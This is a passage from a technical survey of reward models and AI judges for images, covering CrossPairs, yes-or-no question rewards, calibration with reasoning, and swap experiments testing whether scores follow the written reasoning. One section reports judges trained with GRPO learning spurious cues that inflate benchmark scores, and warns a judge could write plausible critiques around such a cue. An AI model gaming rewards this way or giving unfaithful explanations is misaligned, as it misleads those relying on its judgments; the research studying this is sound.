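| UnifiedReward | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, trained to give its verdict as text | 59.8 |
| HPSv3 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, trained as a scalar scorer | 60.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | compares the two images, no preference training | 64.1 |

UnifiedReward and HPSv3 are level, which fits the MSRL result that producing text instead of a number makes little difference by itself. VQAScore is the probability that a model answers yes when asked whether the image shows what the prompt describes. Surprisingly, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 8 points higher with this one question than with a detailed request to compare two images.

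All of these scorers trail Qwen3-VL-32B, a larger judge with no preference training. Hu and colleagues suggest that the scorers learned from images by older generators and do worse on newer ones. A comparison with GenAI-Bench supports this. PickScore and HPSv3 trailed Gemini 3 Pro by only about 3 points there, compared with 14 to 16 points on MMRB2, though the GenAI-Bench results come from different teams.

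EditReward, a scorer specialised for image editing, scored 67.2% on edits with a single source image, slightly above Qwen3-VL-32B (66.4%) but below GPT-5 (74.3%).

Judges trained to write critiques have improved quickly on MMRB2's images. RationalRewards matched the much larger Qwen3-VL-32B, and RubricRM outscored GPT-5. These judges also have newer base models than HPSv3 and learned from different data, so the improvement may not come from the critiques.

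In *MJ-Bench* (2024), an earlier benchmark for judges of generated images, small scalar scorers beat the open judges of the time on image quality and on how well images matched the prompt, while the judges did better on safety and bias. On MMRB2, open judges have since overtaken the older scorers on general preferences. MMRB2 has no safety or bias task, so it doesn't test whether judges keep their advantage there.

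### Better sight without a critique

A scorer that writes nothing before scoring can still improve if it recognizes what is in the image more accurately. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) tests this ability by giving scorers one image with two captions, one true and one false. The false caption changes a count, a position or which object has which property. The scorer should give the true caption the higher score, and guessing is right 50% of the time.

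| Model | Preference accuracy (ImageReward's test set) | Average of eight caption tests | WhatsUp (positions) | CV-Count (counting) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 61.6 | 63.8 | 50.6 | 52.8 |
| HPSv3 | 66.8 | 76.5 | 85.9 | 62.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, HPSv3's base | 56.6 | 89.4 | 97.0 | 70.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, no preference training | 55.3 | 85.4 | 91.2 | 60.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, trained on preferences | 66.3 | 78.4 | 73.2 | 59.0 |
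| Qwen3-VL-2B, trained on preferences and caption pairs | 66.3 | 85.3 | 92.2 | 71.7 |

PickScore performs close to chance on positions and counts. HPSv3 does better, but not as well as its base model. Training the base model on more than a million preference pairs raised its preference accuracy by 10 points but lowered its score on the caption tests by 13. Su and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained the much smaller Qwen3-VL-2B and another small model, SmolVLM2.

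Their explanation is that the two images in a preference pair usually differ in attractiveness as well as content. A scorer can predict many of the human choices from sharpness and style, even if it stops counting correctly.

Several standard remedies did not work. Changing fewer of the network's parameters preserved slightly more of the visual ability but lowered preference accuracy. Averaging the trained network with the original was no better. Training the model's probability of answering "yes" instead of adding a new scoring layer preserved most of the visual ability, but preference accuracy was 2 points lower.

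The remedy that worked was to add training pairs with the same image and different prompts, which Su and colleagues call CrossPairs. To see why this helps, split a score into two parts:

score(image, prompt) = look(image) + match(image, prompt)

Here, look is the image's average score over all prompts, and match is whatever remains. For an ordinary pair with one prompt, the difference between the scores, which is all that the Bradley-Terry loss depends on, is

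[look(preferred) − look(other)] + [match(preferred) − match(other)]

so training can reduce the loss by changing only the look part. When both candidates have the same image, the look parts cancel and the difference is

match(image, true prompt) − match(image, false prompt)

If the photo of three apples has a look of 1.5, and its match is 0.4 with "three red apples" and 0.3 with "four red apples", the scores are 1.9 and 1.8. The difference is 0.1, so the predicted probability that the true prompt wins is 0.52 and the loss is 0.64. Increasing the look raises both scores equally and leaves the loss unchanged, so the scorer can reduce the loss only by better distinguishing three apples from four.

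These pairs need no new images or human votes. Su and colleagues made about 37,000 of them from existing visual question-answering datasets, for example by changing a correct count by one or swapping "left" and "right". They mixed these with about 120,000 of ImageReward's preference pairs. Training on the mixture restored nearly all the lost visual ability and left preference accuracy unchanged at 66.3%.

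The recovery was uneven. On CV-Relation, another test of spatial relations, the scorer trained with the added pairs got 74.5%, below the 78.9% of the version trained without them and the base model's 87.3%. The caption tests also have the same format as the added pairs, which may inflate the result. A better check is the part of MJ-Bench in which people labelled which of two generated images better matches a prompt. There, the added pairs raised accuracy from 62.4% to 68.0%, with the largest gains in counting (66.1% to 75.0%) and positions (67.1% to 75.0%).

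Su and colleagues then used the scorer to improve generators and measured the results on GenEval, which automatically checks whether images contain the requested objects, counts, colours and positions. When used to select the best of 50 images, the repaired scorer reached 64.5% with the generator SD-Turbo and 78.1% with FLUX.1-Schnell, compared with 62.4% and 75.5% for HPSv3. Across all their experiments, it beat the other reward models by an average of 4.0% when selecting images and 5.5% when training generators.

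The repaired scorer beat HPSv3 even though HPSv3 has a larger base model and was trained on several times as many pairs, though HPSv3 remains slightly ahead on preference accuracy, at 66.8%. The two differ in both model and data, so Su and colleagues don't claim a controlled comparison of efficiency.

The comparison with the paper's own scorer trained without the added pairs is better controlled. The two scorers have identical preference accuracy, but they had very different effects when used to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. With the scorer trained on the added pairs, the generator reached 61.5% on GenEval. With the one trained only on preferences, it fell from about 46% early in training to about 39%. An automatic aesthetic score was about the same with either scorer, but there were no human ratings of the trained generators.

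Su and colleagues also tried UnifiedReward-Think, which writes long reasoning. It scored 53.6% on preferences and 69.6% on the caption tests, below plain UnifiedReward's 60.0% and 77.2%. This is weak evidence about reasoning, because UnifiedReward-Think learned only to compare two images and here had to score one at a time. Su and colleagues did not test whether shared-image pairs would also help a judge that writes out its reasoning, though I see no obvious reason why they wouldn't.

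### One yes-or-no question

Better questions can also improve a judge's ratings without further training. In *AlphaGRPO*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (May 2026) generated two images for the prompt "A tree in front partially hides a bench behind it". The tree hid part of the bench in only one of them. They asked Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B to rate both images with VIEScore, which asks for marks out of 10, and both got 0.848.

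VIEScore combines two marks by multiplying them and taking the square root. Marks of 8 and 9 would give √(0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 0.8485, so the judge probably gave both images the same two whole numbers.

Huang and colleagues then asked the same model "Does the tree partially hide the bench?" and measured the probability of "yes". This time the wrong image got 0.592 and the right one 0.914. The model could already distinguish the images, but a general request for a score didn't bring out the difference. Both probabilities are above 0.5, so a plain yes-or-no answer would have tied the images again.

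One example proves little, but the reward that Huang and colleagues built from this idea did well. A language model reads the prompt and turns it into questions about content and visual quality. For a prompt that mentions hot coffee, it might ask whether steam is rising from the cup. Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B answers each question about the generated image, and the reward is

reward = √(average for content × average for quality)

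An image that averages 0.9 for content and 0.4 for quality gets 0.6, a little less than the ordinary average of 0.65, so good content can't fully make up for poor quality.

They trained Bagel, a model that understands and generates images, with this reward and with three others. TIIF-Bench tests how well images follow short and long prompts.

| Reward used in training | TIIF-Bench, short | TIIF-Bench, long | GenEval |
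|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 75.2 | 78.6 | 84.0 |
| HPSv3 | 78.5 | 77.1 | 83.4 |
| UnifiedReward | 79.2 | 77.3 | 83.7 |
| VIEScore | 79.1 | 77.9 | 81.7 |
| Yes-or-no questions | 78.9 | 79.5 | 85.1 |

Only the question-based reward improved all three results. VIEScore used the same underlying model, so comparing those two rows isolates fairly well the effect of how the model is asked. However, the gains are small, and GenEval is the more independent test because the training prompts follow TIIF-Bench's own list of skills. When Huang and colleagues replaced the probabilities with plain yes-or-no answers, the GenEval score fell from 85.1 to 84.0, the same as with no training.

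One model writes the questions without access to the image, and the judge only answers them, so neither writes a critique of the image. The questions split the judgment into parts, as written reasoning is supposed to do. They can miss something the prompt implies but doesn't state, and the reward then doesn't account for it.

### Thinking on and off: S1Arena-MM

A direct test of reasoning compares the same model with reasoning on and off. In November 2026, Lin, Chen and colleagues did this in *S1Arena-MM* with 13 open models on 40 image tasks. Each model had to choose an option immediately with reasoning off, but could first write up to 2,048 tokens with it on. In both cases, Lin and colleagues recorded the probability the model then gave to each option.

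Thinking raised average accuracy on images for all 13 models, by 1.0 to 9.2 points, but it worsened the Brier score, which measures how good the probabilities are, for 10 of them. The Brier score is the sum, over all options, of the squared difference between the model's probability and the truth (1 for the correct option, 0 for the others). Zero is perfect and 2 is the worst possible.

A model's accuracy can improve while its Brier score gets worse if the model becomes overconfident. A model that is right on 60% of two-option questions and always gives its choice a probability of 0.6 has a Brier score of 0.6 × 0.32 + 0.4 × 0.72 = 0.48. If thinking makes it right 70% of the time but raises its stated probability to 0.95, the score becomes 0.7 × 0.005 + 0.3 × 1.805 ≈ 0.55, which is worse.

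| Model | Accuracy, thinking off | Accuracy, thinking on | Brier score, off | Brier score, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.8 | 70.6 | 0.439 | 0.528 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 60.7 | 66.9 | 0.492 | 0.560 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 59.3 | 60.3 | 0.563 | 0.710 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 64.5 | 68.4 | 0.629 | 0.591 |

A likely cause is that the model reads its own argument before it answers. If the argument concludes that option B is better, the probability of B will be close to 1 even if the argument was weak. Lin and colleagues sampled only one thought per question, and averaging the probabilities over several might partly fix the problem.

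A model can be less accurate with short reasoning than with none. When Lin and colleagues cut off DiffusionGemma's reasoning at 128 tokens, its accuracy fell by more than 13 points.

They also tested models that other developers had trained to return probabilities directly, with no text. One of them, d3, is based on Qwen3.8-27B and reached 69.7% accuracy on the image tasks with a Brier score of 0.377. Its accuracy is within a percentage point of Qwen3.8-27B's with thinking, and its probabilities are much better.

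For a reward model, losing good probabilities could matter as much as gaining accuracy. Huang and colleagues' reward depends on the difference between probabilities such as 0.592 and 0.914. If thinking pushed both towards 1, the generator would get less information from the judge.

Most of the S1Arena-MM tasks don't resemble preference judgment, though. They include reading charts, identifying birds, spotting hateful memes and finding factory defects. Only four of the 40 image tasks, with 1,886 of the 23,000 questions, involve judging another model's output. One asks whether an answer contains a hallucination, one whether an agent completed its task, and one whether a generated image matches its prompt. Only the fourth, 500 questions from VL-RewardBench, asks which of two answers people preferred. Lin and colleagues report the effect of thinking on images as an average that weights each task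 equally, so VL-RewardBench contributes one-fortieth of it. Thinking could have lowered accuracy on that task with little effect on the average.

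## Image quality experiments: does the score depend on the reasoning?

Turning a model's reasoning on and off measures how much the reasoning changes its accuracy, but not whether the score depends on what the reasoning says. The most thorough experiments that change the written reasoning while keeping the image the same come from image quality assessment, the task of predicting how people would rate the look of a picture.

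People rate a picture's overall quality, and the average of their ratings is its mean opinion score. The task involves no prompt and no second picture to compare, and the usual measure of a model's success is the SRCC. The two main datasets here are KonIQ-10k, which contains ordinary photographs with natural faults, and KADID-10k, which contains pictures with artificially added distortions.

### Two ways to reward a score

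Q-Insight and VisualQuality-R1, both from 2025, set the pattern for the field. Both are Qwen2.5-VL-7B models trained with GRPO to write a short assessment before giving a score from 1 to 5. Neither reward depends on the content of the assessment.

*Q-Insight* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an answer one point if its score is within 0.35 of the average human rating, and another point for the right format. If people rated a photo 3.2 on average, scores of 2.9 and 3.5 both get the point for closeness, but 3.6 and 1.0 do not. The full model also learned to name the type and severity of a distortion, such as blur or noise, in 7,000 other images. Training on these extra labels raised its average SRCC over seven test sets from 0.739 to 0.783.

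VisualQuality-R1 rewards ranking. Wu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *VisualQuality-R1*, sample six scores for each image and compare each score with those of the other images in the batch. A score for image A implies a probability that A is better than image B:

p = Φ( (this score for A − mean score for B) / √(variance of A's scores + variance of B's scores) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If people rated A higher, the reward is √p, and if they rated B higher, it is √(1 − p). Suppose people rated A higher, B's scores average 3.0, and both variances are 0.05. A score of 3.3 for A gives p = 0.83 and a reward of 0.91. A score of 2.9 gives p = 0.38 and a reward of 0.61. The final reward is the average over all the other images.

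VisualQuality-R1 uses only the order of the human ratings, so it can mix datasets with different scales, such as KADID-10k (1 to 5) and the smartphone photo set SPAQ (0 to 100). Adding SPAQ to the training data raised its average SRCC over eight test sets from 0.777 to 0.791, while Q-Insight's fell from 0.766 to 0.759. The untrained base model scored 0.708.

The trained models' assessments also look more careful, and many researchers took this as a sign that the models had learned to reason about quality. There was already reason to doubt this, because *Building Reasonable Inference for Vision-Language Models in Blind Image Quality Assessment* (2025) describes models that write "the image is clear" and then rate it "poor". Wu and colleagues also warn that their own model may compound early errors "into confidently wrong predictions".

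### Two paths from image to score

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Of Chains and Gains*, set out to find where the improvement comes from. A model that writes before scoring has two paths from the image to the score:

image → written reasoning → score

image → score

The image is still in the model's input when it produces the score, so the image can affect the score directly as well as through the reasoning text. Training could improve the text, this direct path or both, and a reward for the score alone doesn't show which.

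Li and colleagues trained models with both kinds of reward, closeness and ranking, and left out Q-Insight's distortion labels. They then kept each image fixed and changed what came between it and the score:

- **Swap:** replace the reasoning with what the same model wrote about another, randomly chosen image.
- **Filler:** replace it with the same number of filler tokens.
- **Shuffle:** put its own words in random order.
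- **Transplant:** replace it with another model's reasoning about the same image.
- **Steering:** change the network's internal state at the end of the reasoning so that it represents higher or lower quality.

The table shows the results of the swap and the filler on KADID-10k, for models trained on the same dataset. After a swap, the scores can follow the quality of either the image the model is given or the image the text describes, so the table gives the SRCC with the human ratings of each.

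| Model | Own reasoning | Swapped, ratings of the actual image | Swapped, ratings of the described image | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained 7B | 0.601 | 0.053 | 0.598 | 0.651 |
| Untrained 32B | 0.576 | −0.038 | 0.584 | 0.593 |
| Closeness-trained 7B | 0.893 | 0.809 | 0.355 | 0.893 |
| Closeness-trained 32B | 0.819 | 0.393 | 0.667 | 0.806 |
| Rank-trained 7B | 0.931 | 0.920 | 0.108 | 0.930 |

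The untrained models' scores depend almost entirely on the text. When the 7B model's input contains a description of another image, its score is almost unrelated to the actual image's rating, and it predicts the other image's rating as well as it normally predicts the rating of the image it is given. After rank training, the 7B model instead ranks images almost the same way whichever image its reasoning describes.

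Squaring the correlations roughly estimates how much of the variation in the rank of a model's scores comes from the actual image and how much from the described one. The two squares add up because the described image was random, so its ratings are unrelated to those of the actual image. For the closeness-trained 7B model, the actual image accounts for about 65% of the variation and the described image for 13%. For the 32B version the shares are 15% and 44%, so the larger model still depends mostly on its text, although training reduced that dependence. The 32B model also lost much more than the 7B model on KonIQ-10k's photographs, where a swap lowered its SRCC from 0.819 to 0.509.

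### Missing text and false text

The results of the swap and filler experiments seem to contradict each other. The untrained 7B model's performance collapses when its reasoning is swapped for false text, but it does slightly better with filler than with its own reasoning.

With filler in place of the reasoning, the image is the only source of information about quality, and all of these models can score from it directly. With swapped reasoning, the text disagrees with the image, and the untrained models rely almost entirely on the text. The filler test therefore shows whether a model needs the reasoning, while the swap test shows whether the reasoning influences the score. Wrong reasoning can make scores much less accurate even when the model doesn't need reasoning to score the image.

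Shuffling the words also made little difference (at most 0.019). This is a weaker test than the filler test, because a shuffled assessment still contains words such as "blurry" and "sharp".

A judge that loses little accuracy when it answers without writing may still rely on its reasoning when it does write. UnifiedReward-Think lost little accuracy without writing, and so did the untrained models here, but the untrained models' scores depended heavily on the text whenever there was any.

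Swapping the text works like a controlled perceptual error. If a photo is badly blurred and the swapped text calls it sharp and well lit, that text is much like what a judge that misread the photo would write, but the experimenters know it is false and have changed nothing else. On this reading, a false description carries over almost fully to the untrained models' scores and hardly affects the rank-trained 7B model's scores.

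But a real misreading could be harder to discount than swapped text, because it may be one wrong detail in an otherwise accurate description, while swapped text is wrong throughout and may describe a different scene. A real misreading also starts in the model's processing of the image, so the direct path from image to score may contain the same mistake. A model that can't detect the blur will score the photo too high even if it ignores its text.

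The results also cover only quality ratings, not choices between answers to a prompt. Blur and noise are visible without much reasoning, so the direct path is probably at its strongest here. Checking whether an image shows three red apples to the left of a bowl takes several steps, and a judge may depend more on its written notes for that. The rank-trained model's resistance to false text may therefore not carry over to judges of generated images.

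If swapping in an assessment of a different picture leaves the ranking nearly the same, the assessment can't be the reason for the score, so the text doesn't explain the score.

### Transplants and steering

The trained models' reasoning contains useful information, even where the models barely use it. The next table, also for KADID-10k, shows the results when Li and colleagues swapped reasoning between each trained model and the untrained model of the same size.

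| Trained model | Untrained model, own reasoning | Untrained model, trained model's reasoning | Trained model, untrained model's reasoning | Trained model, own reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness-trained 7B | 0.601 | 0.876 | 0.879 | 0.893 |
| Rank-trained 7B | 0.601 | 0.861 | 0.909 | 0.931 |
| Closeness-trained 32B | 0.576 | 0.792 | 0.659 | 0.819 |

At 7B, either a trained model or a trained model's text is enough to get nearly all of the improvement. The untrained model reaches about 0.87 when given a trained model's text, and the trained models reach 0.88 or more with the untrained model's poor text. The text matters more at 32B, where the trained model loses 0.16 without its own text. Li and colleagues conclude that training improved both paths, and that better text did not make the score depend more on the text.

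This is surprising because the reward doesn't depend on the text. But GRPO reinforces the whole answer, and accurate assessments probably lead into good scores more often than inaccurate ones do, whether or not the scores depend on them.

For the steering test, Li and colleagues found the direction in the network's internal state that best predicts an image's rating, then pushed the state of the last reasoning token along it by up to one point on the five-point scale. The SRCC changed by at most 0.005, no more than when they pushed in an unrelated direction.

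That is weaker evidence than the swap, because the push altered only the last token and the model could still use all the earlier words of its reasoning when it produced the score. The SRCC would also miss an effect that raised every score equally, because the order of the images would stay the same.

### Better scores or steadier ones?

A model that samples its text with some randomness gives the same image different scores on different tries. Training may improve results partly by reducing this noise, which would fit Wu and colleagues' observation that the spread of VisualQuality-R1's scores shrinks steadily during training.

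Li and colleagues sampled 512 scores per image from every model. With one sample per image, the trained models' SRCC was 0.03 to 0.46 higher than that of their untrained counterparts. The researchers then treated the samples as 512 complete sets of scores for a test set and picked the set with the highest SRCC. Even the untrained models' best set had a lower SRCC than a single set from the trained models.

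Averaging the samples for each image helps the untrained models much more. Suppose two images have true scores of 3.2 and 3.0, and each sampled score has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. A single sample of each puts them in the right order 61% of the time. Averaging 16 samples of each cuts the standard deviation to 0.125 and puts them in the right order 87% of the time.

On test sets from the same source as the training data, the trained models did much better than untrained models whose scores were averaged over many samples. On unfamiliar data, the averaged untrained models often matched or beat a single sample from the trained ones. Training therefore seems to improve the mapping from image to score only for the kinds of images it covers. On other images, it mostly makes one sample as reliable as the average of many, which is still useful because it avoids running the model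 many times per image.

### Cues that have nothing to do with quality

A reward that depends only on the score can also teach a model to use the wrong evidence. To test this, Li and colleagues added a cue to the scoring prompt while training Qwen2.5-VL-7B on KADID-10k. There were four kinds:

- an arbitrary letter, A or B
- a statement that the image came from a good or a bad source
- a preliminary rating of 4.50 or 1.50
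- a neutral sentence, printed once or eight times

For each kind of cue, one version went with highly rated images and the other with poorly rated ones in about 90% of the training set. A control model trained on the same images with the cues shuffled, so they did not predict the ratings. At test time, Li and colleagues kept the pairing, reversed it or removed the cue. The table gives the SRCC of the models trained with a predictive cue.

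| Cue | Same pairing as in training | Reversed pairing | No cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | 0.843 | 0.799 | 0.821 |
| Source | 0.881 | −0.027 | 0.781 |
| Preliminary rating | 0.878 | −0.011 | 0.760 |
| Repeated sentence | 0.891 | 0.594 | 0.827 |

The control models scored between 0.814 and 0.825 in every condition. The other four models beat them by 0.026 to 0.069 when the pairing was intact, and would have looked like better judges of quality on any benchmark with the same bias. All four fell behind the control models when the pairing was reversed, and two no longer agreed with people at all.

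The repeated sentence is the most worrying case because it has no connection to quality. The version paired with good images in training raised the score of an identical image by an average of 0.59 points out of 5. Models that had learned to use the source or the preliminary rating also did worse than the control when there was no cue, so learning the shortcut seems to have made them somewhat worse at judging images.

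The untrained model was already sensitive to some cues. For example, a higher preliminary rating raised its scores by 0.82 points. GRPO with shuffled cues cut this effect to under 0.01 points. The reward can therefore teach a model to use or ignore a cue, depending on whether the cue predicts the ratings.

Cues in real data are less obvious than a sentence repeated eight times, and a 90% match with the ratings is high. But real data does contain cues, such as the look of a particular generator in GenAI-Bench's videos, and a judge could learn to write a plausible critique around one.

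### Scoring from the text alone

Another way to measure what the reasoning contains is to remove the image and have the model score the text alone. *Guiding Perception-Reasoning Closer to Human in Blind Image Quality Assessment* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) showed that Q-Insight can give an image and its caption inconsistent scores. In *Understanding Pure Textual Reasoning for Blind Image Quality Assessment*, Li and Nishida (2026) measured this gap over six test sets. They had the version of Q-Insight without distortion labels write an assessment of each image, then score that assessment without seeing the image. Removing the image lowered its average SRCC from 0.789 to 0.713.

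Most of the ranking therefore survives in the text, but a fair amount of visual detail does not. Li and Nishida tried three ways of training the model to close the gap:

- Training it to write the text from the image and then score from the text alone gave 0.712, no better than before.
- Giving it the human rating, having it write an explanation and then scoring from the explanation gave 0.725. RationalRewards uses a similar idea when its teacher explains a known choice.
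- Having it write and score with the image present, and then also rewarding it if the text alone led to a good score, gave 0.762.

The last method made the text more informative but did not make the model better at judging images, since the score with the image present stayed at 0.789.

A text can also reveal the score by stating the verdict, for example by ending with "overall quality is poor". When Li and Nishida deleted words such as "good", "moderate" and "poor", the results barely changed (from 0.762 to 0.760 for the best method). The models must therefore get most of the information from the rest of the text, which includes descriptions of blur and focus.

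The success of text-only scoring is consistent with the swap results. It shows that the text is nearly enough to produce the score, while the swap on the rank-trained model shows that the score doesn't have to come from the text.

### The case for the reasoning

*Reasoning as Representation* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), from the team behind Q-Insight, makes the strongest argument that the text matters. It argues that models that reason before scoring do well on unfamiliar images because of the written reasoning. An image takes up about 1,000 tokens in the model's input, while the written reasoning takes up fewer than 100. The reasoning keeps what matters for quality and drops details peculiar to one dataset, so a score based on it should transfer better.

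When Q-Insight produces its score, 95% of its attention goes to the reasoning text and 5% to the image. Plots of the model's internal representations show images from KonIQ-10k and SPAQ in separate clusters, while the assessments of those images overlap much more. In another experiment, two versions of the model used the same image encoder but had language parts trained on different datasets. On two unfamiliar test sets, their correlations with human ratings differed by less than 0.01.

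The attention figure is only weak evidence, since Li and colleagues found that replacing the text with filler barely reduced performance. Their averaging test also suggests that much of the ability to handle unfamiliar images came from the base model.

Zhao and colleagues also compared GRPO with and without written reasoning, a comparison that most of the judges in this field lack. The average SRCC over seven test sets was 0.783 with reasoning and 0.744 without, but the model with reasoning was the full Q-Insight, which also learned from distortion labels. A version of Q-Insight that writes its reasoning but trained only on scores reached 0.739 on the same sets, no better than the model without reasoning. The distortion labels are therefore a more likely source of the gain than the reasoning.

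The same researchers then built RALI, a model that scores images without writing out any reasoning. They trained a small image encoder to match each image with Q-Insight's assessment of it, then added a simple way to turn the result into a score. RALI averaged 0.779 against Q-Insight's 0.783, with about 4% of the parameters and 3.4% of the running time. Without the matching step, it averaged only 0.727, though that version also lacked the varied samples of text that the full method used. As with UnifiedReward-Think, the text seems to have been useful for training but unnecessary afterward.

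*Q-Ponder* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is the best example of gains from longer reasoning. The researchers had Qwen2.5-VL-72B assess KonIQ-10k images, dropped the 20% of assessments whose scores were furthest from the human ratings, and trained a 7B model on the rest with the human ratings filled in. They then trained the model with GRPO, using a reward that falls gradually as its score moves away from the human one.

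| Version of Q-Ponder | Average SRCC over six test sets |
|---|---|
| Supervised, no reasoning | 0.754 |
| Supervised, 100 to 200 tokens of reasoning | 0.774 |
| Supervised, 700 to 800 tokens of reasoning | 0.800 |
| Long reasoning, then GRPO | 0.821 |

Cai and colleagues report that they kept everything else constant. However, the figures in the first row are identical to those the Q-Insight paper gives for its own supervised baseline, except that the results for two test sets are swapped. That row probably comes from another team's model, so the benefit of reasoning over no reasoning is uncertain. The 0.026 gain from short to long reasoning is safer evidence. DeQA, an earlier model that outputs a score without reasoning, averaged 0.813 on the same test sets, only 0.008 below the finished Q-Ponder.

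Q-Ponder's written assessments also became more accurate during GRPO, although the reward covered only the score and the format. Gemini 1.5 Pro graded the assessments from 0 to 5, and the average accuracy grade on KADID-10k rose from 2.86 to 3.40, while completeness fell slightly. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that a single model did the grading and that no person checked it.

They also give an example of a wrong description accompanying a wrong score. For a photo of two white chickens drinking, which people rated 22.6 out of 100, a model praised the clear subject and vivid colours and gave it 76.5. When the description mentioned blur, noise and low brightness, the score was 24.1. They present this as reasoning guiding the score, but failing to notice the blur would have produced both the wrong description and the wrong score. Only a test like the swap can distinguish between the two explanations.

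### Rewarding the reasoning separately

If rewarding the score doesn't make the reasoning faithful, the reasoning needs its own reward. In *MR-IQA-2* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the model describes what is wrong with an image, an image editor tries to fix those faults, and a separate judge scores the image before and after. The increase in the judge's score is the reward for the reasoning tokens only. The rating tokens get a separate reward for agreeing with people.

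On 5,866 test images, edits based on MR-IQA-2's reasoning raised the judge's score by an average of 0.79. Edits based on Q-Insight's reasoning raised it by 0.21, and edits based on the untrained model's reasoning lowered it by 0.14. Because the same judge had supplied the training reward, a test with a different editor and with Q-Insight as the judge is fairer. In that test, the average gain was 0.38 with MR-IQA-2's reasoning and 0.14 with Q-Insight's. When GPT-5.6 Sol picked the best of the three edits, it chose MR-IQA-2's 81% of the time.

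MR-IQA-2's average SRCC was 0.812, barely above the 0.810 of its predecessor MR-IQA, which had a reward for ratings but none for reasoning. This fits the swap results, since a model whose score comes mostly from the image has little to gain from better text.

An improved image also doesn't fully prove that the reasoning identified the right flaws, because advice to sharpen the picture and reduce the noise would improve many photos, whatever was wrong with them. Yuan Li's team could check for this with a swap of their own, by editing each image according to the reasoning about a different one and measuring how much of the improvement remains.

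## Perception-Judge: how a misread image becomes a wrong verdict

In the swap experiments on image quality, researchers supplied the false text. In ordinary use, false text comes from the judge misreading an image or from the answer it is judging. In June 2026, researchers led by a group at the Korean university KAIST measured how often each leads to a wrong verdict and trained a judge, Perception-Judge, to avoid both.

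### Earlier evidence from VL-RewardBench

The idea that judges fail more at seeing than at reasoning goes back to *VL-RewardBench*, released in November 2024. GPT-4o, one of the two best judges tested, picked the preferred answer in only 65.4% of the 1,250 pairs (65.8% in the results table). All seven smaller open models scored below 50%. The paper reports an error rate above 67% on pairs that depend on which objects are present or what they are, against an average of 41.8% on reasoning problems.

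That comparison exaggerates the difference. The developers chose most of the benchmark's pairs because small models had misjudged them, but they did not filter the reasoning pairs this way. Qwen2-VL-7B, which missed 80.9% of the recognition pairs, was one of the four models used for filtering. When the developers instead drew pairs at random with the same mix of tasks, Google's Gemini models got more than 95% right.

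The strongest judges also don't fit the pattern well. GPT-4o, which wasn't used in the filtering, did almost as well on hallucination pairs (67.6%) as on reasoning problems (70.5%), and Gemini 1.5 Pro did better on hallucination (72.5%) than on reasoning (64.2%). Still, the benchmark shows that large models share many of the small models' misreadings.

Scores have risen since then. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the last column is the mean of the three categories.

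| Judge | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 49.1 | 67.6 | 70.5 | 62.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, not trained as a judge | 39.0 | 52.0 | 64.2 | 51.7 |
| R1-Reward, a trained 7B judge | 63.8 | 85.7 | 64.8 | 71.4 |
| VL-MDR, a trained 7B reward model | 71.3 | 75.2 | 69.1 | 71.8 |
| MSRL | 75.4 | 78.2 | 74.2 | 75.9 |

The Qwen3-VL-8B and R1-Reward figures come from the *MSRL* paper by Wang and colleagues, and the VL-MDR figures come from *Learning What Matters* (2026). In *Rationale Matters* (2026), the judge Proxy-GRM reached 93.1% on the hallucination pairs and 75.2% overall. The overall figure is probably also an average of the category scores, because if it were the accuracy over all pairs, Proxy-GRM would have scored below 50% on the pairs outside the hallucination category.

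Small trained judges now beat GPT-4o easily on hallucination pairs but barely, if at all, on reasoning problems. Some of that progress may come from training on similar data, since the hallucination pairs come from three public preference datasets and developers also use such data to train judges.

### Misreading and anchoring

Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, study judges that fail to mark down an answer whose claims about the image are false. They call this perceptual judgment bias and separate two causes. The first is insufficient perceptual capability (here, misreading), in which the judge sees the image wrongly, so a false answer looks right. The second is response-anchored judgment (here, anchoring), in which the judge can read the image correctly when asked about it directly, but accepts the answer's description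 when it judges.

The published examples aren't sorted by cause, but one looks like misreading. The image is a line chart, and the question is "Is Web Green greater than Yellow?" The answer said no, claiming that the yellow line is above the green one everywhere. The green line is higher, and the human rating was 1 out of 5. Flex-Judge-VL-7B, an open judge that learned to evaluate from text alone, made the same claim about the lines in its critique. It praised the answer's accuracy, detail and logic, and gave it a 5.

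Anchoring is easier to recognise in another example. The question is how many more Nobel Prize winners Canada had than Italy in the 1990s, based on a table that lists 8 for Canada and 1 for Italy. The answer gave 7 and 3, a difference of 4, and the human rating was again 1. In its critique, Flex-Judge took the right numbers from the table and calculated the right difference, 7. It then called the answer's calculation correct, quoted the false sentence as accurate, and rated the answer 5.

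In the Nobel example, the judge had written down everything it needed to reject the answer. The chart example is less clear, because the critique only repeats the answer's claim. The critique alone doesn't show whether Flex-Judge misread the chart or never checked it, so Park and colleagues also ask the judge a direct question about the image.

### How often judges catch a false claim

The test starts with a correct answer and alters it in two ways. Suppose a photo shows three chairs and the question is how many legs they have in all.

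- **Correct answer:** there are three chairs with four legs each, so 12 legs.
- **Altered in what it says the image shows:** there are four chairs with four legs each, so 16 legs.
- **Altered in its reasoning too:** there are four chairs with four legs each, and 4 + 4 = 8 legs.

The judge should score the correct answer above both of the others. The judges that Park and colleagues started from preferred the correct answer more than 80% of the time when the other answer had both the description and the reasoning wrong. When only the description was wrong, their accuracy fell by more than 10%.

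The next table covers answers with only a false description. A wrong choice counts as misreading if the judge also failed the direct question about the image, and as anchoring if it answered that question correctly.

| Judge | Correct answer preferred | Misreading errors | Anchoring errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.5% | 14.0% | 16.4% |
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B | 76.6% | 9.4% | 14.1% |
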